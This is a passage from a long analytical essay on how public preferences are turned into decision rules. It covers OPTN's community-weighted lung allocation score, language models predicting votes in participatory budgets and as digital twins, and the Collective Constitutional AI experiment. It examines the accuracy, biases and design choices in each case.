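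An organisation that only needs to predict typical choices can therefore probably keep the linear model. But a model with high average accuracy can still be systematically wrong in particular cases, such as patients with one and three dependents.

More efficient questioning won't fix a wrong formula either. In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question it expects to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found in simulations that this method required fewer questions when answers were slightly noisy but could do worse when preferences were very unstable. When a simulated person followed a small decision tree and the program used a linear model, it at best found the closest linear approximation, and its predictions remained fairly inaccurate.

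## Organ waiting lists in the United States: weights set with community input

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their kidney scores on real patients. But comparisons made by patients, relatives and hospital staff informed an official American policy for allocating lungs from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, has ranked lung candidates by a single score since March 2023, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

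The old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, mainly by distance, blood type and age, and ranked people only within each class. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for OPTN's board, Miller and Alcorn (2021) give the example of a very sick patient with a compatible blood type, 251 nautical miles from the donor, who could never rank above a healthier patient with an identical blood type at 249 miles.

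The new score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k W_k R_k ,$$

where $R_k$ is the patient's rating on factor $k$, from 0 to 1, and $W_k$ is the most points that factor can earn. The weights add up to 100. This is a linear preference model, like the ones fitted in Pittsburgh, except that a single model applies to the whole country. OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, which includes transplant doctors and patient representatives, had to choose both the weights and the rating scales.

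### From comparisons to weights

In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited people to compare six goals: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, access for patients whose biology makes them hard to match, access for patients under 18, priority for people who had donated an organ, and efficient placement. For each of the 15 possible pairs, participants chose the more important goal and said by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such answers into weights.

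Suppose someone compares just three goals. She considers urgency three times as important as survival and five times as important as efficiency, and survival three times as important as efficiency. Each cell below shows how many times as important the row's goal is as the column's.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.637 |
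| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.258 |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.105 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together, and dividing by the sum of the means gives the weights. (Saaty used the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives identical weights when there are three goals.)

Her answers don't quite fit together. If urgency is three times as important as survival, and survival three times as important as efficiency, then urgency should be nine times as important as efficiency, and she said five. To measure the misfit, multiply each number in a row by the weight of its column's goal, add up the results, and divide by the row's own weight. For urgency this gives

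$$\lambda = \frac{1(0.637) + 3(0.258) + 5(0.105)}{0.637} \approx 3.04,$$

whereas perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3. The consistency index is $(\lambda - n)/(n-1)$ for $n$ goals, here about 0.019. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three goals, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. Saaty's rule of thumb accepts anything up to 0.10.

The check is useful because contradictory judgments can produce the same weights as consistent ones. Someone who rates urgency three times as important as survival, survival three times as important as efficiency, and efficiency three times as important as urgency gets a weight of one third on every goal, as does someone who considers the goals equal. The consistency ratio is 1.15 for the first person and 0 for the second.

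The simplest way to combine participants' preferences is to average their weights. If a second participant gives the same answers with urgency and survival swapped, the averages are about 0.10 for efficiency and 0.45 each for urgency and survival, even though neither participant weighted those two equally.

A deeper weakness is that the questions have no units, so a participant can say that urgency matters more than efficiency without knowing how many days of life or miles of travel are at stake. OPTN (2020) records that on 21 October, staff showed the committee what its answers implied. One day less of expected survival on the waiting list would count as much as being 47 nautical miles closer to the donor, whereas under the old rules it counted as much as being 1.2 miles closer. One member found these figures unsettling and said that including numbers in the questions would have changed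 the answers. Staff had considered asking about detailed cases, much as the Pittsburgh researchers did, but thought that this works less well with patients.

The committee repeated the exercise two days later, after hours of discussion, and its weight on efficiency fell from 9% to 6%. According to OPTN (2020), staff pointed out that this would mean flying lungs across the country for a difference of 15 points on the old 100-point lung score, and one member doubted that the committee wanted so low a weight. Several members had tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but the calculation, which uses all the comparisons at once, gave urgency 2.2 times the weight of survival. If specialists couldn't get the weights they intended, other participants' weights probably didn't match their intentions exactly either.

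### Who answered

Miller and Alcorn count 196 participants. OPTN (2020) reports that 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients or their relatives, and 9% worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals. Only 5% called themselves general public or "other". Of 57 people in the patient group, 67% were transplant recipients or their relatives, and 17%, only about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. The patient group included many people from around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

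Most groups ranked children and survival after transplant near the top, and prior donors and efficiency last. Staff of procurement organisations ranked prior donors first, gave efficiency more weight than other groups did, and ranked hard-to-match patients last. OPTN's staff suggested that the procurement staff were worried about sending blood samples across the country for matching tests. A group of about 18 people, though, has little effect on a plain average.

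OPTN's staff argued that informed participants matter more than a large sample. That is a fair reason to ask transplant nurses and former patients, but it means the results can't represent American opinion in general. Some patients found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

### From the exercise to the policy

Analysts worked out which weights would best reproduce the old rules' rankings. The table compares those weights for adult donors with the results of the exercise and the weights that OPTN adopted.

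| Goal | Old rules | Community | Committee, second attempt | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | about 20% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | about 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | about 16% | 17% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | 0% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The community figures for urgency, survival and biology are estimates. Miller and Alcorn say that the community gave about 25% each to urgency and survival and about 40% to biology, but these total 90%, which leaves too little for the other three goals. The exchange rates that staff presented in October 2020 imply roughly 20% each for urgency and survival, which leaves about 16% for biology.

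The largest change by far is in efficiency, where the adopted weight matches the community's. The adopted weights differ most from the community's wishes on prior living donors. The committee reasoned that these donors very rarely need a lung, that the urgency rating would already reflect any harm from having donated, and that giving them 12% would leave less for other patients. Some people asked for more than 5% during the 2021 public comment period, but the committee kept its figure.

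The committee used simulations to settle much of the rest. The national transplant registry's model predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the adopted weights. Counting urgency twice as much as survival would have cut deaths to 231, but equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles, while the share of lungs travelling by air would fall from 81% to 79%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that raising the weight given to children above 20% improved their chances little, so the committee did not need the 31% weight from its own results.

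Participants' written comments also influenced how the committee measured survival. Many objected that the exercise's measure, survival one year after transplant, was too short. The committee had expected to keep it for lack of data, but switched to five-year survival after the registry found that it could predict this about as reliably.

Federal law had fixed the goals before the participants answered, so they could influence the balance between these goals but could not remove any. The regulations require OPTN to rank patients by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. OPTN may consider where a patient is listed only when these aims require it. A 1984 statute also requires it to address children's particular needs.

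The rating scales were the committee's own work, and they affect how much each weight counts. For a patient expected to survive $d$ days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency points are

$$25\times\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}.$$

A patient with 30 expected days gets 18.9 points for urgency, and one with 325 gets 0.44. A straight-line scale would give the second patient 2.7. The committee chose a curve because each day matters more to someone who has few left. But in November 2020 its chair said that most adult candidates had between 325 and 365 expected days (OPTN, 2020). Most would therefore get less than half a point for urgency, so it would hardly affect their order. Survival after transplant has a straight-line scale, so it would usually affect their order much more, despite the equal weights.

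### Blood type and the results so far

The choice of scale disadvantaged patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of the total. The committee scored blood type, height and antibodies on the same steep curve because all three limit how many donors a patient can accept. On that curve, a patient whose antibodies rule out 99.99% of donors gets nearly all of the five points, while one who cannot accept 50% of donors gets only 0.45 points.

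Committee members saw the danger early and voted 13 to 1 in October 2020 to give blood type a separate scale. A month later, staff argued that patients with the same loss of donors should get the same points, whatever the cause, and the committee agreed to model a shared curve. OPTN corrected the blood-type points on 27 September 2023, about six months after the launch. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the corrected points as the full five for type O, 2.24 for B, 0.30 for A and none for AB. The committee later proposed further help for type O patients, but the board told it to deal with logistics first.

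The logistical problem was that procurement organisations were increasingly skipping patients on the list. OPTN (2025) reports that the number of hospitals on each list had grown by 50% since the switch. One committee member calculated that offering a lung to the first 20 or so patients in turn could take at least 11 hours, because hospitals get an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour per patient. In 2024, about 15% of lungs went to patients out of sequence, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

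HRSA linked the rise to continuous distribution, noting that compliance had fallen most where the new rules had changed allocation most. The link is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and out-of-sequence lung placements were falling again by the autumn of 2025 without any change in the rules. The benefits were also disputed. At the committee's meeting on 17 November 2025, summarised by OPTN (2025), a member said the system had reduced deaths on the waiting list, while HRSA's representative replied that improvements couldn't be credited to it alone. The registry's representative added that short patients, who are disproportionately women, still had less access to transplants, and that having type O blood as well multiplied the disadvantage.

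All twelve committee members who voted that day wanted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. When asked for a fallback, nine chose to raise the weight on efficiency to 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The change took effect in May 2026 and reduced every other weight proportionally, so urgency and survival now count for 23.6% each.

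The new distance scale has a larger effect than one would expect from the extra five points. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points less than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, nearly twice what a type O patient gets for blood type. In simulations, the change shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and raised deaths on the waiting list slightly, by less than the margin of error.

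OPTN asked for public comments only after the change was in force. Several commenters on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* object that the board overrode its own experts and put convenience ahead of patients. One is a woman whose sister needs a second transplant and is hard to match because she is small. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also criticised the lack of evidence and the use of emergency powers. The measure lapses after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the board adopts or replaces it.

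### Kidneys

OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys in early 2022, and *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reported the results that April. The kidney committee then got a new simulator that, according to *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. Researchers could therefore test thousands of policies, and committee members could search for good ones on an interactive website.

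With such a tool, people can say how much extra travel they would accept to prevent a death instead of stating weights in the abstract, and a program can look for weights that produce that tradeoff. This would avoid the problem the lung committee had with missing units, but participants would depend on the simulator being accurate.

The kidney version has not replaced the older rules. OPTN had paused work on continuous distribution for other organs, and in November 2025 its board was still discussing what the lung decision meant for restarting it. An anonymous commenter on the lung change said that most out-of-sequence allocation involves kidneys. If so, continuous distribution can't be the main cause of out-of-sequence allocation across all organs, since kidneys don't use it.

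### Who set the weights

The participants probably shaped the lung policy. Turning the community's weights into the adopted ones requires moving about 10 of the 100 points between goals, compared with 17 when starting from the committee's own second attempt. The committee had put urgency well ahead of survival, but it adopted the equal balance that the community favoured. Valapour, who worked on the simulations at the registry, says the weights can be adjusted to reflect the "contemporary and collective ethos of the lung transplant community".

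But the simulations also supported equal weights and a low weight on efficiency, and many committee members already wanted to move in that direction, so the match doesn't prove that the exercise caused the result. Staff had told the committee from the start that it didn't have to adopt the exercise's numbers. The committee kept those that the simulations supported and cut the one for prior donors, which it thought unnecessary.

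UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network under contract, wanted a method to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. The exercise only partly did this, because the committee settled two ethical questions when it chose the scales: how steeply priority should rise as death approaches, and how much extra priority type O patients deserve for having fewer possible donors.

On balance, the exercise informed the experts, who made the decisions. It most clearly influenced how urgency was weighed against survival and the move to a five-year measure. It gave participants no lasting control, because the board could raise the weight on efficiency in 2025 without asking anyone to compare the goals again.

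## City budgets: language models as stand-in voters

Every lung patient has the same set of measurements, so one formula can score them all. City budget projects are harder to put into a formula. In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside money, and residents propose projects, such as a playground or a concert series, and vote on which to fund. Next year's proposals may have little in common with this year's except that people describe them in words. A language model can process these descriptions, so researchers have tried using one in place of the small linear model.

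The simpler method is to give the model a description of a person (age, politics, survey answers, perhaps past votes), the list of projects and the voting instructions, and ask how this person would vote. The other method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on many people's past choices. Both methods produce a ballot that a program can count, but neither provides a weight vector to inspect, and the reasons a model gives for its vote may not be what produced it.

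The main motive for using language models as stand-in voters is low turnout. Only 8% of eligible voters took part when Madrid held an online vote on renovating one of its main squares. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) later proposed "voting avatars", programs that learn a citizen's views and vote on the citizen's behalf.

How accurate the predictions need to be depends on their use. A program that votes on someone's behalf has to predict that person's choices correctly. When organisers use predictions to fill in missing votes, individual errors matter less as long as they aren't biased in one direction. A simulated population only needs to produce the right totals, so its members needn't match real people. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses language models to forecast each project's vote total in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw without simulating individual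 voters.

Predicting each resident's vote as accurately as possible can distort the totals. Suppose 60% of the residents with the same profile prefer a playground to a bike lane. The best guess for every resident in this group is the playground, which is right 60% of the time but gives the playground 100% of the votes. Drawing each vote at random with 60–40 odds gets the totals right, but then only 52% of the individual predictions are correct.

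### Zurich and Brazil

Later work has followed the pattern of two studies from 2024, although their models are now well out of date. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) started from an online experiment in which 180 university students had voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 francs on 24 projects in Zurich. They then had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 fill in 180 ballots each. In some runs, each model voter got a persona, a short description based on one student's survey answers about districts, types of project and costs.

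| Model voters | Overlap with the matching student's ballot | Agreement with the students' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Overlap is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. When both voters pick five projects, an overlap of 0.30 means they share about two. Random picking would average 0.13. Agreement is the share of project pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.54 means 77% of pairs were in the same order. The best version was therefore much better at ranking the projects than at predicting what any one student wanted.

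The personas helped, but GPT-4 followed them too literally. The students gave only about half their votes to their own district or favourite type of project, and GPT-4 gave more. Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because of a stereotype about what students want.

Changing the ballot format affected the models' overall rankings more than the students'. Yang and colleagues compared four formats: approving any number of projects, picking exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points. Agreement between the rankings from different formats averaged 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that its agreement with the original was −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up. Each ballot came with a plausible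 explanation, so these effects were visible only in the totals. The experiment didn't vary the order for the students, who might also have shown some order effect.

The model voters' choices also varied less than the students'. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4's votes about as varied as the students', and agreement with the students' ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. But the added variety was mostly random and didn't show what individual students wanted.

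Yang and colleagues did not test a simple formula, although a linear model could have used the same information as the language models. The 24 projects were all the combinations of four districts, three types and two costs, and the personas contained the students' views on exactly those features.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 67 policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of these proposals. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time and most of the others around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

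They compared the models with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the party-line rule makes no prediction. That shows the models had learned more than party loyalty, but a tougher test would be to compare them with a rule that predicts everyone will choose whichever proposal was more popular in the training half.

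These predictions were less personal than the term "digital twin" suggests, since a digital twin is a model of one particular individual. The program was given facts such as age, education and politics for the people in the test half, but none of their choices. Two people with the same profile would therefore get the same predicted votes.

Gudiño and colleagues measured a proposal's popularity by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

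A 5% sample is 13 people, and the researchers added predictions for about 51 more, so most of the votes in the combined count were predictions. Each proposal appeared in only about 13 real choices, so the win rates were very noisy, and almost any sensible smoothing would help. The "population" was the 267 volunteers, not Brazil. The improvement was larger when the researchers predicted further choices by people whose other answers were in the training data, probably because those answers carry information that a demographic profile lacks.

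The order of the proposals affected the models' answers here too. Before fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever proposal came first. Even after fine-tuning, swapping the two proposals sometimes changed more than 30% of a model's answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis by the study's first author, reprints these results without updating them with newer models.

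### A real city budget

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used ballots from a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau and surveys of the voters. They compared real ballots with those predicted by language models by checking pairs of options. The match averaged 84.5% for American presidential elections, which have two candidates, but 5.7% for the Aarau ballot, which had many projects. An ordinary neural network trained on the same survey answers did slightly better than the language models.

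The model ballots matched the real winning projects much better than they matched individual voters' ballots, especially under equal shares, the rule Aarau used. Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Under this and a related rule, the model ballots reproduced about 70% of the outcome, well above the share they reproduced when the most popular projects were funded first.

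Majumdar and colleagues take this as evidence that a fair voting rule protects the result from the models' errors. The finding may reflect the rule more than the models. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, and in Aarau 84% of its winners stayed the same even when the researchers removed 80% of the voters without replacing them.

They also tested whether predicted ballots could stand in for people who don't vote, the use that matters most to a city with low turnout. They removed the ballots of voters who resembled likely abstainers (people with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions) and substituted predicted ones. For the voters with little interest in politics, this restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement than it did for randomly chosen voters. But all these people had voted and filled in surveys. Residents who do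 neither may want different things, and the researchers could not check this.

### Digital twins against simple baselines

Later studies gave models far more information about each person. In the largest test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a digital twin of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Accuracy for each answer is one minus the twin's error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin's answer of 6 scores 0.83 if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

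| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers did not significantly change accuracy compared with demographics alone. They did raise the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, but it was still low at 0.20, and lower on political questions. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. These results come from GPT-4.1, and Peng and colleagues did no better with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Later models may do better, but a larger model can't supply facts about a person that the profile leaves out.

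Peng and colleagues describe more encouraging results from an earlier project, which built twins from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. The twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when asked the same questions again. But the data aren't public, and Peng and colleagues couldn't tell how much the test questions overlapped with the interviews. A high accuracy score can also mean little, since random answers reach 0.629 in their own baselines.

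The twins' estimates of a group's average opinion were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated opinions with a real poll of a South Korean panel that deliberated in 2017 about two nuclear reactors. It reports that agents built from respondents' own survey records failed to reproduce even the panel's initial opinions.

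### Errors that fall on particular groups

A model can be right about most people and still misrepresent a group. Suppose 50 of 100 men vote Democratic, and a model predicts 85 of the 100 votes correctly. If it mislabels 13 Democrats as Republicans and only two Republicans as Democrats, it understates the men's Democratic share by 11 percentage points. If its mistakes split about evenly, its estimate stays close to 50%.

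*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports a similar result from testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on survey respondents from three American presidential elections. For 2020, the model predicted 85% of 5,141 votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was only three points off. But its predicted Democratic share was 10.6 points too low for men and 3.5 points too high for women, which made the gender gap more than three times its real size. For voters with no more than a high school education, the predicted share was 10.8 points too low. The 85% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the profiles included each voter's ideology, which predicts a two-party vote well by itself.

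Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't correct its mistakes, because Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of respondents. Its errors also don't cancel out as more voters are added, because one model produces everyone's vote. When Qi and colleagues told the model not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community, the error for Native Americans in 2020 grew from 12 to 26 points, although this group had only 89 people.

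Changing the profile worked better, but its effects were unpredictable. Leaving out gender cut the largest gender error by 42%, and leaving out education cut the largest education error by 64%. But leaving out race moved the predicted Democratic share for Black voters from within a point of the true figure to 18.5 points too low. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases, so an organiser who checked only that would have missed such errors. Finding them requires each group's real votes, which a city doesn't have for residents who don't vote.

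Other studies also found lower accuracy for people with less education. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted college-educated volunteers better than the rest, and Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. If those residents also vote less often, a city would rely on predictions most for the people whose choices the models predict least accurately. The Aarau result points the other way, but it comes from one town and covers only people who voted.

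### Delegates in use

No city appears to have counted predicted votes in a real budget. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. Its nine categories include translation, moderation and simulation, but not voting on residents' behalf. AI may have a larger role in shareholder voting. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* mentions reports that JPMorgan is replacing outside advisers with an AI system for voting on $7 trillion of clients' assets, though the bank had given few details.

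The closest thing to a public trial is Habermolt, a website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on 159 agents and 140 debates. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins debates by itself, writes an opinion, and ranks proposed group statements. The Schulze method picks a winning statement from the agents' rankings.

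Opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.75 against 0.65. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic and those users were probably more interested in it. Still, the result is consistent with the lack of variety in Zurich and in the twins.

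Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but people who delegate because they lack time are also unlikely to check their agent's work. A correction also doesn't carry over to similar debates the agent has already joined.

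### Votes that nobody cast

One argument for stand-in voters is that they could represent people who don't vote. A rough prediction of those people's votes may be better than none, because counting only those who turn up also misrepresents the public. Gudiño-Rosero adds that stand-ins could let people express a view on each proposal, whereas an election makes them choose between whole party programmes. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested personal voting agents in February 2026 for online organisations whose members vote on decisions. BeTrueCore, which is developing a rival system, agrees that low turnout is a problem but wants people to keep voting themselves.

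The objection is strongest where turnout is lowest. If a city with Madrid's 8% turnout predicted everyone else's vote, there would be more than 11 predicted votes for each real one. The result would mostly reflect one company's model and somebody's choice of what to put in the profiles, even though it would look like full participation. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that some people abstain on purpose, and they don't advocate casting votes on their behalf. A city that wants to know what non-voters think could interview a random sample of them. Many would refuse, but on Peng and colleagues' figures even a small sample could compete with the twins.

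Delegation also raises the question of whether a program should vote as the person would or as it judges best for the person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on 100 invented American voters. When the models gave most weight to the voters' long-term interests, their votes moved towards the expert view on subjects such as vaccination, and towards the answer the model gives when no voter is described on contested subjects. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Because the voters were invented, nobody can say which votes would have served them better, but an organiser who asks for "best interests" hands some of the decision to the model.

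A more modest option is for the model to advise residents, who then vote themselves. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested Gemini's party recommendations on German survey respondents. For a slim majority, Gemini suggested a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. For just under 70% of respondents, its suggestion matched a conventional calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties. But it recommended the far-right AfD too often and some smaller parties too rarely. If many voters took such advice, their votes would reflect the same biases, but each voter could still ignore the suggestion.

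## Chatbot rules written from public votes

In the budget experiments, language models stood in for voters. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, instead had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model to follow the rules with the broadest support.

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Training on many such choices makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that the grader would pick. Anthropic's employees had compiled the principles used for Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues,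 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles instead.

Unlike the Pittsburgh researchers, Huang and colleagues combined votes on general principles and built no preference models, so they had no prediction of what any participant would think of a particular response. The result is a text instead of a formula, and a language model has to interpret it. The project also doesn't allocate a scarce good, but the decision is still shared because everyone who uses the chatbot gets the same rules.

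### Recruitment and voting

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, aiming to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because unscreened pilot participants had submitted confused statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that this screening wouldn't distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But probably far fewer had both discussed generative AI and read about it recently, so the sample probably favoured people who follow technology.

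The participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that governments and researchers use to find out what large groups think. Users see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on, but in this project they had to cast 30 votes first. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The published average of 34 is apparently the number of votes per submitted statement. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, off-topic statements and requests that new principles couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

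### Consensus across two groups

Polis groups people who vote alike. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each person's votes to a point on a flat map, where people with similar votes are close together. A clustering program then divides the map into opinion groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid participants.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ and the set of opinion groups $G$, this is

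$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

where $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. A pass counts the same as a disagreement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The statements that made it into the constitution scored about 0.723 or more. Here are two invented statements:

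| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Second statement | 100% | 65% | 88% | 1.00 × 0.65 = 0.65 |

This cutoff excludes the second statement but not the first, although more people agree with the second. About 28% of either group can block a statement by not agreeing with it, however the other group votes. In the smaller group, that is 107 people, or a tenth of all participants.

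This protects only people whose votes put them in a group together. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement, it still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. A small minority with a shared concern, such as people with a particular disability, may well be spread across both groups and have no veto.

Luck also played a part. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each got about 139, of which only about 49 came from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance alone can easily move a score near the cutoff by 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably that close. (Coordinated voting could move scores too.)

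Most statements were not very divisive. Huang and colleagues scored each one from 0, when everyone voted the same way, to 1, when agreement and disagreement were equal, and the median score was 0.25. They conclude that Americans largely agree on how a chatbot should behave. That may be true of the statements people thought of, but it is easier to agree that a chatbot should be honest than to agree on what it should tell someone about abortion.

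### The organisers' choices

The organisers had to make decisions of their own to turn the votes into a constitution. Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* and Huang and colleagues' paper are unusually open about those decisions.

| Decision | What the organisers chose | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A sample of US adults | Recruit through social media or AI affinity groups |
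| Screening | Only people familiar with generative AI | Teach newcomers about it at greater length |
| Platform | Polis | All Our Ideas, a similar site for which they had built a prototype |
| Examples | 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Pick a different set |
| Moderation | Drop requests that seemed infeasible or were about product features | Put them to the vote |
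| Selection | Keep the statements with the highest scores | Keep every statement and weight it by its score |
| Length | 95 distinct ideas, as in Anthropic's constitution | Set another cutoff |
| Duplicates | Merge similar statements | Leave them in, so that popular ideas count more |
| Wording | Rewrite each statement as an instruction to choose a response | Insert the original words into a standard sentence |
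| Training prompts | The same prompts for both constitutions | Write prompts that suit the public's principles |

The organisers chose 95 ideas because they didn't know how well training would work with a text very different from Anthropic's own constitution. That constitution therefore determined how many of the public's ideas they included.

Merging duplicates affected how much each idea counts, because the grader judges responses by individual principles and an idea that appears in several of them has more influence. Anthropic's constitution repeats itself (the word "harmless" appears six times), whereas the organisers turned ten of the public's statements about bias and objectivity into four principles. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and it isn't sure whether merging them was right. The final list has 75 principles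 with no weights, so choosing the "more convenient" response formally counts as much as choosing the one least likely to cause harm.

The rewording could also change what a statement meant. Participants had agreed that AI should never control humans. In the constitution, this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which turns a ban into a preference between two responses.

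Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 examples made much difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 75 principles contain one of those examples, alone or merged with similar statements from participants. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution, so the examples introduced some of the overlap between the two texts.

### What changed in the chatbot

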